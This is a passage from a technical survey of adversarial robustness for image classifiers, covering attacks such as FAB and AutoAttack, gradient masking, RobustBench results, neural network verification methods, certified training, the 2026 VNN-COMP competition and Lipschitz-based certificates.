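
PGD tests one value of ε at a time. A minimum-norm attack searches for the nearest misclassified input, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the robust radius. Carlini and Wagner's version maximises the loss minus λ times the size of the change to the input, and searches for the λ that gives the smallest successful change.

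Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, reuse the distance formula for linear classifiers. Their attack, FAB, approximates the network near the current point by a linear function. If f_c is the score of the correct class and f_l that of a rival, the estimated distance to the boundary between them is

|f_l − f_c| / ‖∇f_l − ∇f_c‖\*,

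where ‖·‖\* is the dual norm. FAB picks the rival with the nearest boundary and moves to a point on it, chosen as a compromise between the point nearest the current position and the point nearest the original image. Whenever the network misclassifies the new point, FAB goes a tenth of the way back towards the original and continues from there. In this way it follows the boundary to closer and closer examples. It finishes with a short search along the line between the original and the best example found. For a linear classifier the approximation is exact, so the method finds the true radius of 1.71 in the example above.

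An attack that searches for the smallest change that causes an error needs only one run per image to give attacked accuracy at every ε. If a model classifies four images correctly and the attack finds errors at distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.05, attacked accuracy is 50% at ε = 0.03 and zero at ε = 0.05. However, Croce and Hein found that existing attacks sometimes drastically overestimated the smallest successful change.

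### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identify two mundane reasons why PGD often fails, its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, but it turns a lead of 1 for the true class into a lead of 1,000, and the computer then rounds the other classes' probabilities to zero. With cross-entropy, the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD stops moving. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests had an ordinary accuracy of 81.3%, and an improved PGD with cross-entropy lowered this only to 79.7%. With a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the attack lowered it to 41.2%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes the same rounding problem in networks trained on voting data, which often gave one class a probability of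 exactly 1.

Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where a logit is a raw class score. It divides the gap between the true class and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged. APGD replaces PGD's fixed step size with one that adjusts automatically, starting at 2ε. At set intervals, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

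AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with FAB and Square Attack. It uses the same settings for every model and counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The last column below shows the most that each attack fell short of the best attack on the same model, across all models without random components. The shortfall is the difference, in percentage points, between the model's accuracy under the two attacks.

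| Component | Search method | What it adds | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Gradient steps away from the true class | Speed, and the best results on randomised defences | 89 points |
| Targeted APGD with DLR | Gradient steps towards each of nine other classes | Resistance to score scaling | 12 points |
| Targeted FAB | Minimum-norm search towards nine classes | Small changes, with no step size to tune | 59 points |
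| Square Attack | Random changes, up to 5,000 queries | No need for gradients | 70 points |

Every attack in AutoAttack except targeted APGD sometimes failed badly, but at least one always worked well. AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the original evaluation for 48 of 49 models from recent papers, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the one remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of an attack that used 180 restarts and needed much more computation. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

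### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues described three ways a defence's design can cause it. The defence may include an operation with no useful gradient, add randomness that makes the gradient from one run unreliable for the next, or use a computation so long that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

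They developed a way around each. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16 before classifying an image. A small change in a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. But the rounded value is close to the original, so the attacker can run the real defence forwards and then compute the gradient as if rounding left the pixel unchanged. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws, which is called expectation over transformation. If a defence cleans an image through a long optimisation loop, the attacker searches only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, which avoids differentiating through it.

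Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a leading 2018 conference without proofs of robustness, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients.

They also listed warning signs: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds errors that a gradient attack misses, or an attacker with an unlimited budget sometimes fails, even though it could replace the image altogether. A defence can show none of these signs and still be weak. *Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of these checks, comparing white-box and black-box results before it begins its main tests.

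The remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. Few defence papers included one in 2017, but by 2020 nearly all did. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) nevertheless broke all thirteen defences it examined, without new techniques. Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that defeated an earlier defence. Others had maximised a loss that could reach its highest value without the model making an error. The paper concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

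Two entries on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, illustrate the problem. RobustBench publishes each model's accuracy under standard AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack.

k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, the outputs (5.0, 4.9, 1.0) become (5.0, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image turns them into (4.9, 5.0, 1.0), the result jumps to (0, 5.0, 0). The gradient gives no warning of these jumps. The paper that proposed k-WTA reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD with cross-entropy left 40.0%, while FAB did not succeed on a single image. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left 20.4%, so a black-box attack beat the white-box ones. The full AutoAttack result was 18.50%, and running Square Attack with 30 restarts alongside APGD reduced it to 7.40%.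 On a different k-WTA model, Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack left 0.16%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) attributes that attack's success to 400 PGD steps and a gradient averaged to smooth out the jumps.

A more recent example is *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds an operation before each activation function of an adversarially trained network. If an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the operation replaces it with that average. This is meant to block small variations that help an attacker more than they help the classifier. Adding it to the leading model on RobustBench raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operation has zero gradient near the average, which obstructs an attacker as well as training, though Amini and colleagues mention it as an obstacle only to training. When APGD used BPDA to get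 around the zero gradient, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the original model. This removes the apparent improvement, but it doesn't prove that MeanSparse made the model less robust, because both models' figures are upper bounds.

Only four of RobustBench's 99 CIFAR-10 entries for this budget have a lowest known accuracy more than half a point below their AutoAttack accuracy. Two use MeanSparse, one uses k-WTA, and the fourth contains a block that solves a differential equation. Adversarial images built against the network that the fourth model was based on helped to reduce its accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. AutoAttack seems to be much more reliable for adversarially trained networks without unusual components, although few of them may have faced a determined adaptive attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, a separately developed attack,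 matches AutoAttack on such networks, which gives some support to this view. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes AutoAttack as widely considered the most reliable benchmark, but the paper's own defence is a component that alters activations, and a standard AutoAttack score is least conclusive for that kind of change.

Defences that clean images before classifying them are still hard to evaluate. *Keep It Real* (2025) studied several that compress and reconstruct the image. One, Hyperprior, did well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and some versions of BPDA. Another, designed to produce realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under the same adaptive attacks. Against this second defence, attacks with a budget of 16/255 sometimes worked better with an approximate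 gradient than with the true one. An evaluator who tried only one kind of gradient could have overestimated the robustness of either defence.

Privacy researchers have made the same mistake. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers had tested these defences with fixed attacks, and simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

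### The CIFAR-10 ranking and its apparent ceiling

As of April 2026, the highest accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 was 73.71%, from a model that scored 93.68% on unaltered images. On the same list, an ordinary network scored 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack, and Mądry and colleagues' early adversarially trained network scored 44.04% under attack. No entry dated from after 2024, so the record had stood for about two years among submitted models.

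The leading model came from a study of whether more computation could solve the problem. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters. They used between 5 million and 100 million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10, at seven levels of quality. They then fitted formulas to the networks' test loss, a mixture of the losses on ordinary and attacked images. For images of perfect quality, one of these formulas is

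L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the data. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and dataset grow, but E remains. Converted into accuracy under attack, this remaining loss corresponds to a plateau near 90%.

The fit indicated that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount, reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the older network, which had 267 million. The new record came from also increasing the computation, to a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching about 90% would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

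That estimate extrapolates by almost nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training method. A better method could have a higher plateau or reach the same one with far less compute, so 90% is not a universal limit. Still, given this estimate, enlarging current models is unlikely to solve the problem.

Bartoldson and colleagues also tested whether people could classify the attacked images. AutoAttack fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these images. The team members' average accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the altered images than on the originals. The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers were correct, or if one person was correct with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object.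 For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, because the attack had produced a recognisable picture of another class.

If people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the model got right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The agreement is suggestive, but the study involved only three people, all from the research team. The figure also does not measure human robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network rather than people.

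A change of 8/255 can therefore alter what people see in a CIFAR-10 photograph, although it usually looks harmless. This may happen more often as models improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gaziv and colleagues, which found that altered images mislead people more easily when the attacked network is robust. Unlike in the invariance-based examples described earlier, where the model kept its answer while the meaning changed, the model here sometimes switches to the answer people would give, and the benchmark counts this as an error.

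Without the 727 invalid images, the leading model's accuracy under attack is 79.49%, and the estimated human average is 96.46%. Yang and colleagues' measurements of the distance between classes imply that some classifier could give every altered test image its original label. That classifier would, by human judgement, mislabel the images that now show something else.

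## Lower bounds from exact verification and bound propagation

To certify an input x with true label y, a verifier bounds the smallest margin that any allowed change can produce,

m(x) = min_{x′} min_{i≠y} ( f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) ),

where x′ ranges over the perturbation set and f_i is the network's score for class i. If m(x) is positive, the network labels every allowed x′ correctly. Each x′ that an attack tries gives an upper bound on m(x), while a verifier looks for a lower bound. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, distinguishes complete verifiers, which compute m(x) exactly if they have enough time, from incomplete ones, which compute a cheaper lower bound. A positive lower bound is a certificate. A negative one leaves the question open.

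Most of this research concerns ReLU networks, which alternate layers of weighted sums, Wx + b, with the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron is unstable if its input z can be positive for some allowed x′ and negative for others. Without unstable neurons, the network would be linear on the whole perturbation set, and the dual norm would give m(x) directly. With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of signs, each with its own linear function.

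A network with one input and two neurons is enough to compare the methods:

f(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Let f be the margin of a two-class model, with input 0 and a perturbation budget of 1. Since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, the smallest margin is 0.2, at x = ±1, so the model is robust. But both neurons are unstable, and a verifier must prove robustness without using this identity.

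### Why exact verification is hard

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which evidence for a "yes" can be checked quickly. "Does this network have an adversarial example within ε?" is in NP because one can check a proposed example by running the network on it. An NP-complete question is at least as hard as any other in NP, and nobody knows an algorithm that avoids exponential running time on the worst cases. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved that deciding whether an ordinary attack exists within an ℓp ball is also NP-complete. Proving that no adversarial example exists is coNP-complete, and nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of this that others can check quickly.

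Exact verification is hard because ReLU networks can compute logical formulas. The standard hard problem, 3-SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false for each variable satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "p or q or not r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. A network can start from 1 and subtract one such term per condition, so its output is 1 only if every condition holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 don't correspond to truth values, but a second output can rule them out, because ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is positive for those inputs and zero at 0 and 1. Finding an input that gives the outputs 1 and 0 therefore solves the 3-SAT problem, which has about 10³⁰ possible assignments when there are 100 variables.

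Such networks are also used to test verification software for bugs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 100 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Half are built from formulas with a solution and half from formulas without one, so the right answers are known in advance.

The online guide *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification* cites a 2018 result by Weng and colleagues that even estimating the robust radius to within a constant factor is NP-hard. Unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, any fast method must give very loose bounds on some networks. Both results are about worst cases, however. A network that classifies photographs need not contain a hard logic puzzle, and verifiers succeed on many such networks.

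### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks a range of possible values for each neuron. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie in a box with centre μ, extending r on each side. After the weighted sums, the values lie in a box with

centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. To pass the box through the ReLUs, the method applies ReLU to the lower and upper end of each range. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out these steps, which repeat until they reach the scores.

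For f, the input box has centre 0 and radius 1, so both x and −x lie in [−1, 1]. After the ReLUs, both ranges are [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The last layer has two weights of −1 and a bias of 1.2, so its output interval has centre 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.2 and radius 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The margin therefore lies in [−0.8, 1.2], and the proof fails because the lower end is negative.

The value −0.8 would require both ReLUs to output 1, so x would have to be 1 and −1 at the same time. Intervals don't record how neurons depend on each other. In a deep network, the resulting error carries into the next layer's ranges and usually grows.

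### Linear relaxations

A tighter method also records how each neuron's output a depends on its input z. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then a = ReLU(z) satisfies

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), the smallest convex region containing the graph of ReLU on this range. If the verifier allows each neuron's input and output to be any point in its triangle, finding the smallest margin becomes a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently.

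For f, both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1. The upper side of the triangle gives ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these inequalities cancels x and gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) ≤ 1. Therefore f(x) ≥ 0.2, and this bound is exact.

Solving a linear programme for every image and every rival class is slow on large networks. CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps the upper line but replaces the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line a ≥ αz, where α is between 0 and 1. To bound the margin from below, it works backwards from the output, substituting the upper line for each ReLU with a negative weight and the lower line for each one with a positive weight, until only a linear function of the input remains. The minimum of that function over an ℓp ball follows from the dual norm. Both output weights of f are negative, so CROWN uses the two upper lines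 and also gets 0.2.

The lower lines matter when a verifier has to bound f from above, for instance because a later layer subtracts f. If the two neurons use slopes α₁ and α₂, the upper bound is 1.2 + |α₁ − α₂|. Equal slopes give the true maximum of 1.2, while slopes of 1 and 0 give 2.2. α-CROWN refines this method by using gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the tightest bound.

### Splitting on unstable neurons

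A verifier can improve any of these bounds by splitting the problem by the sign of an unstable neuron's input. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], so interval arithmetic gives f(x) ≥ 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The same bound holds by symmetry when x is between −1 and 0, so after one split even interval arithmetic gives the true minimum.

Branch and bound repeats this step. It computes a lower bound for each case, discards the cases where the bound is positive, and splits the others on another neuron. It stops when no cases remain, which proves robustness, or when it finds a counterexample. Once it has split on every unstable neuron, the network is linear in each remaining case, so the method always reaches an answer given enough time.

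Some networks need more splits. Consider

g(x₁, x₂) = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1.

Its true minimum is 0.5, at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The input of each ReLU ranges over [−2, 2], so interval bounds give a lower bound of 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. The triangle relaxations give ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. These upper bounds sum to x₁ + 2, which can be as large as 3, so the lower bound is −0.5 and the proof fails. Branch and bound then splits on the sign of x₁ + x₂. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the lower bound is 0.5, which proves that case. If it is positive, the lower bound is still −0.5, so the method also splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂. Both resulting cases have a lower bound of 0.5.

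| Method | Lower bound on f | Lower bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.8 | −1.5 |
| CROWN | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Triangle relaxation, split on one neuron | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Triangle relaxation, split on both neurons | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| True minimum | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Mixed-integer programming hands the same case distinctions to a general-purpose solver. It gives each unstable neuron a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and adds the constraints

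a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ us, and a ≤ z − l(1 − s).

When s = 0, these constraints force a = 0 and z ≤ 0, and when s = 1, they force a = z and z ≥ 0, so together they describe ReLU exactly. If s may take fractional values, the constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. The solver starts from this relaxation and then branches on s.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. According to Ladner and colleagues, it computes CROWN-style bounds on graphics processors, optimises the slopes, and includes the constraint from each split in the bound. It also adds cutting planes, which are linear constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values. For smaller networks it uses mixed-integer programming, with the ranges l and u computed by CROWN.

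### What relaxations cannot prove

Choosing different lines would not fix the failure on g, because the triangle is already the smallest convex region around one ReLU. Without splitting, no method that encloses each neuron separately in a convex region can prove a bound better than −0.5. Salman and colleagues named this limit the convex relaxation barrier in 2019. Better optimisation can bring CROWN up to the triangle's bound but not past it.

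Interval arithmetic has stricter limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network that classifies three points, there is a true robustness statement about those points that intervals cannot prove. They also showed that, for any radius below 1, one can construct a finite set of points, each 2 apart from the others, that no network with one hidden layer can classify with an interval proof at that radius. The separation argument given earlier shows that robust classifiers for these points exist, so the obstacle is the method of proof.

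A verification method can overcome the single-neuron barrier by considering several neurons together. In g, the two ReLUs can each reach 2, but their sum never exceeds 2. A method that considers the pair can add this constraint and prove the bound of 0.5 without splitting. The verification methods PRIMA and k-ReLU derive such constraints for small groups of neurons, but the computation required grows quickly with group size.

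Even these joint constraints cannot always give the exact margin. In f, the outputs of the two ReLUs are (1, 0) at x = 1 and (0, 1) at x = −1. Any convex region that contains both pairs also contains (0.5, 0.5), although at least one output is always 0. Suppose a later layer subtracts the smaller output from 0.2. The true margin is always 0.2, but a relaxation that handles one layer at a time gives −0.3, however well it treats the neurons within each layer. Mao, Zhang and Vechev later proved that multi-neuron relaxations remain incomplete in general, even if they treat any fixed number of layers jointly and optimally. They also proved that such relaxations become exact if one divides the input region into suitable convex pieces or adds suitable neurons to the network.

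### Certified training

Verifiers perform worst on networks that were not trained for verification. De Palma adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 2/255. A branch-and-bound verifier, given up to 600 seconds per image, certified the network on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images.

Certified training addresses this by putting a lower bound on the margin into the training loss. With two classes, the cross-entropy loss at margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). For f, an attack that finds x = 1 gives a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.60, while the interval bound of −0.8 gives a loss of 1.17. Adversarial training would reduce the first loss, and certified training would reduce the second, which is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Lowering the interval loss changes the weights so that the interval bounds become tighter, which makes the trained network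 easier to verify. Training usually starts with a tiny ε and raises it gradually, because at the full ε the initial bounds are too loose to guide training.

Pure interval training costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, so newer methods mix the two losses. MTL-IBP uses

α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss),

which for f with α = 0.1 is about 0.66. SABR instead computes intervals over a smaller box placed around an adversarial example. Neither loss is a true upper bound on the worst case, so the training itself guarantees nothing, and a complete verifier has to supply the certificates afterwards. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, varied α in a related method on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As α fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also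 rose for a while and then dropped sharply, because the networks had become too hard to verify.

Interval training has often produced higher certified accuracy than training with linear relaxations, even though linear relaxations generally give tighter bounds, which are closer to the true worst case. Melis and colleagues report that *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, by Jovanović and colleagues, attributed this to tighter relaxations making the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise.

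A small change in the input range can make the upper bound on f jump. A common rule in CROWN sets the slope α to 1 if u ≥ −l, and to 0 otherwise. On the range [−1, 1], both neurons get slope 1, and the upper bound on f is 1.2. If the range becomes [−1, 1.01], the neuron with input −x has l = −1.01 and u = 1, so its slope drops to 0 and the bound jumps to 2.2. A gradient step does not account for such a jump. Interval bounds are looser, but they change continuously with the weights.

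Tuning may partly explain the paradox. Kaulen and colleagues used an automated search to retune several methods, including CROWN-IBP, which uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the final bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94%, compared with 55.99% for plain IBP, and its ordinary accuracy was also higher. At 8/255, plain IBP had slightly higher certified accuracy, 35.35% against 34.41%. Tighter bounds can therefore help at small radii, although CROWN-IBP still does worse than the methods that combine intervals with attacks.

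### Current results on CIFAR-10

The table gives recent results for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius ε = 2/255. All the models use the seven-layer convolutional network CNN-7, except the one in the last row, which uses a wider version. CC-Dist and AD-CERT train a network to match an adversarially trained one while penalising loose interval bounds. CC-Dist matches the adversarially trained network's internal features, and AD-CERT matches its output probabilities.

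| Model | Reported by | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CNN-7 from VNN-COMP | Ladner and colleagues | 83.54% | 66.04% |
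| Wide CNN-7 from VNN-COMP | Ladner and colleagues | 85.37% | 60.28% |

The leading scores are too close to rank with much confidence, since retraining the same model from a different random start also changes them. Differences in set-up change them even more. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher network and settings, its certified accuracy was 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's figure, though they acknowledge that further tuning might close part of the gap. Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the test images, which they describe as seemingly common in this field and clearly problematic. When they used separate validation images instead, the trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy at this radius were worse for every method.

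The last two rows come from the proposer of a competition benchmark, who ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of the 10,000 test images. The verifier timed out on 6.58% of images for CNN-7 and on 14.33% for the wide version. If it found a proof or a counterexample for every other image, the robust accuracy of CNN-7 is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and that of the wide network is between 60.28% and 74.61%. These ranges overlap, so the wide network might be more robust.

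Longer time limits may not be worth the extra computation. Kaulen and colleagues found that reducing the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image did not change the best trade-offs for each method on CIFAR-10. For the MTL-IBP models, the shorter limit cut total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

Certified accuracy has improved much less at 8/255. AD-CERT reaches 35.84%, less than half a percentage point above retuned IBP, a method from 2018 and 2019. SortNet, a network built to have a small Lipschitz constant, reaches 40.39%, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

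### The 2026 verification competition

VNN-COMP is an annual competition in which the organisers run all the verifiers on machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points and a wrong answer loses 150, which discourages guessing. The organisers presented the 2026 results in July, with α,β-CROWN first, vibecheck second and PyRAT third. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on a language model. A deliberately simple entry that ran PGD and then α-CROWN, without splitting, finished ninth of thirteen.

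The benchmarks show roughly how large a network verifiers can attempt. The largest network has 138 million parameters and classifies ImageNet photographs, but some of its test cases allow changes to only one pixel. The two vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, each have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of unmodified CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the perturbation budget is only 1/255.

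The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network is written. For one benchmark, Li and Nguyen rewrote existing networks so that they compute exactly the same function but have more unstable neurons. This makes verification harder without changing each network's robust radius.

Rounding is a more basic problem, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while computers run networks with limited precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample to it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 the organisers checked each counterexample against the original limits, using one fixed version of the software that runs the network. Cases very close to the boundary can still come out differently on another system. A certificate with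 a tiny margin may therefore not hold for the network as it is actually run, unless the verifier accounts for rounding errors, as PyRAT can when run on a CPU.

### Attacking a network and training a robust one

The complexity results so far concern networks whose parameters are already fixed. Marro and Lombardi proved that attacking a ReLU classifier is NP-complete, while finding parameters that make such a classifier robust is complete for the class Σ₂P, even if it only has to be robust at a single input.

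An attacker needs to know whether some x′ in the ball changes the prediction, and anyone can check a proposed x′ by running the network once. A defender needs to know whether there exist parameters such that the prediction stays the same for every x′ in the ball. Checking proposed parameters requires verifying the network, which is itself a coNP-complete problem. The defender's question has the form "there exists, such that for all", which places it in Σ₂P, the class of questions that would be in NP if a computer could answer any NP question in one step. Most complexity theorists believe that Σ₂P is strictly larger than NP, and on that assumption robust training is harder than attacking.

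The proof again uses logical formulas, with some variables representing the network's parameters and others representing its inputs. The problem definition can also restrict which parameters are valid. Without such a restriction, the task could be trivial, since setting all the weights to zero gives a constant classifier.

Marro and Lombardi suggest that the asymmetry helps explain why attackers have broken so many defences. Certified training partly avoids it by replacing the problem with an easier one, deciding whether some parameters make the interval bound positive. This problem is in NP because anyone can check proposed parameters by propagating intervals through the network. But the search rejects networks like f, which are robust but have no interval proof.

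A defence that runs at inference time can reverse the asymmetry. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack runs an exact attack on every incoming input to check whether the prediction is stable within ε. This check is NP-hard. An adversary limited to ε cannot defeat it, and finding a successful attack with a larger budget is Σ₂P-hard. Running an exact attack on every input takes too much computation for practical use, so Counter-Attack is a proof of concept.

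These theorems describe worst-case networks and don't show how hard typical ones are. Attacking is NP-hard, yet ordinary attacks often work very well. When Marro and Lombardi computed exact robust radii for small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the best result from a pool of seven standard attacks exceeded the true radius by only 2% to 5% on average. They argue that the difference between "there exists" and "for all" should still matter in practice, because Σ₂P logic problems are usually much harder to solve than ordinary satisfiability problems. Nobody has proved a comparable hardness result for networks trained on natural data.

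## Lower bounds from Lipschitz constants

The verifiers in the previous section run from scratch on every image and can take minutes each time. A Lipschitz constant bounds how much a network's output can change relative to the size of a change in its input, anywhere in the input space. Given this constant, certifying an image takes one forward pass and a division.

### The certificate

Let F(x) be the list of a network's class scores, and suppose that F is L-Lipschitz in ℓ2:

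‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ.

Let y be the top class and j any rival. The gap between F_y and F_j closes fastest if one score falls and the other rises by the same amount a. The gap then shrinks by 2a, while the list of scores moves a distance of √(a² + a²) = √2·a. The gap has therefore shrunk by √2 times the distance moved, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (Hölder's inequality for ℓ2) confirms that no other movement does better. A change δ can lower the margin M(x) by at most √2·L‖δ‖₂, so the prediction stays the same as long as

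‖δ‖₂ < M(x) / (√2·L).

When L = 1, an input with a margin of 0.5 has a certified radius of 0.5/1.414 ≈ 0.354. Papers usually report certified accuracy at ℓ2 radii of 36/255 ≈ 0.141, 72/255 ≈ 0.282 and 108/255 ≈ 0.424. If correctly classified, this input counts as certified at the first two radii but not at 108/255, which would need a margin of about 0.6.

An ℓ2 perturbation of size 108/255 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two of the 255 brightness steps each, or a single value by 108 steps. Certified accuracies at these radii are therefore not directly comparable with the ℓ∞ results in the previous section.

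Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and L by 10, so the radius stays the same, as Chiron and colleagues point out. For a large radius, a network needs margins that are large relative to L.

### Why ordinary networks get useless bounds

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard. The usual upper bound multiplies the constants of the layers. For a layer that computes Wx + b, the constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU has a constant of 1.

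The product of the layers' constants is exact only if every layer stretches the same change by its maximum factor, which rarely happens. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is about a million and the true constant is still 1.

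Real networks have bounds of similar size. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) lists a product bound of 195,633 for an ImageNet classifier trained with GloRo, even though GloRo is designed to keep this bound small. At that value, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of 0.00004, about a hundredth of one brightness step in a single colour value.

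Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, can give tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constant by analysing all the layers together. LipDiff, one such method, gave a bound of 52,546 for a network with the same architecture but different training. It took more than eight hours and 117 GB of memory, and the resulting radii would still be tiny.

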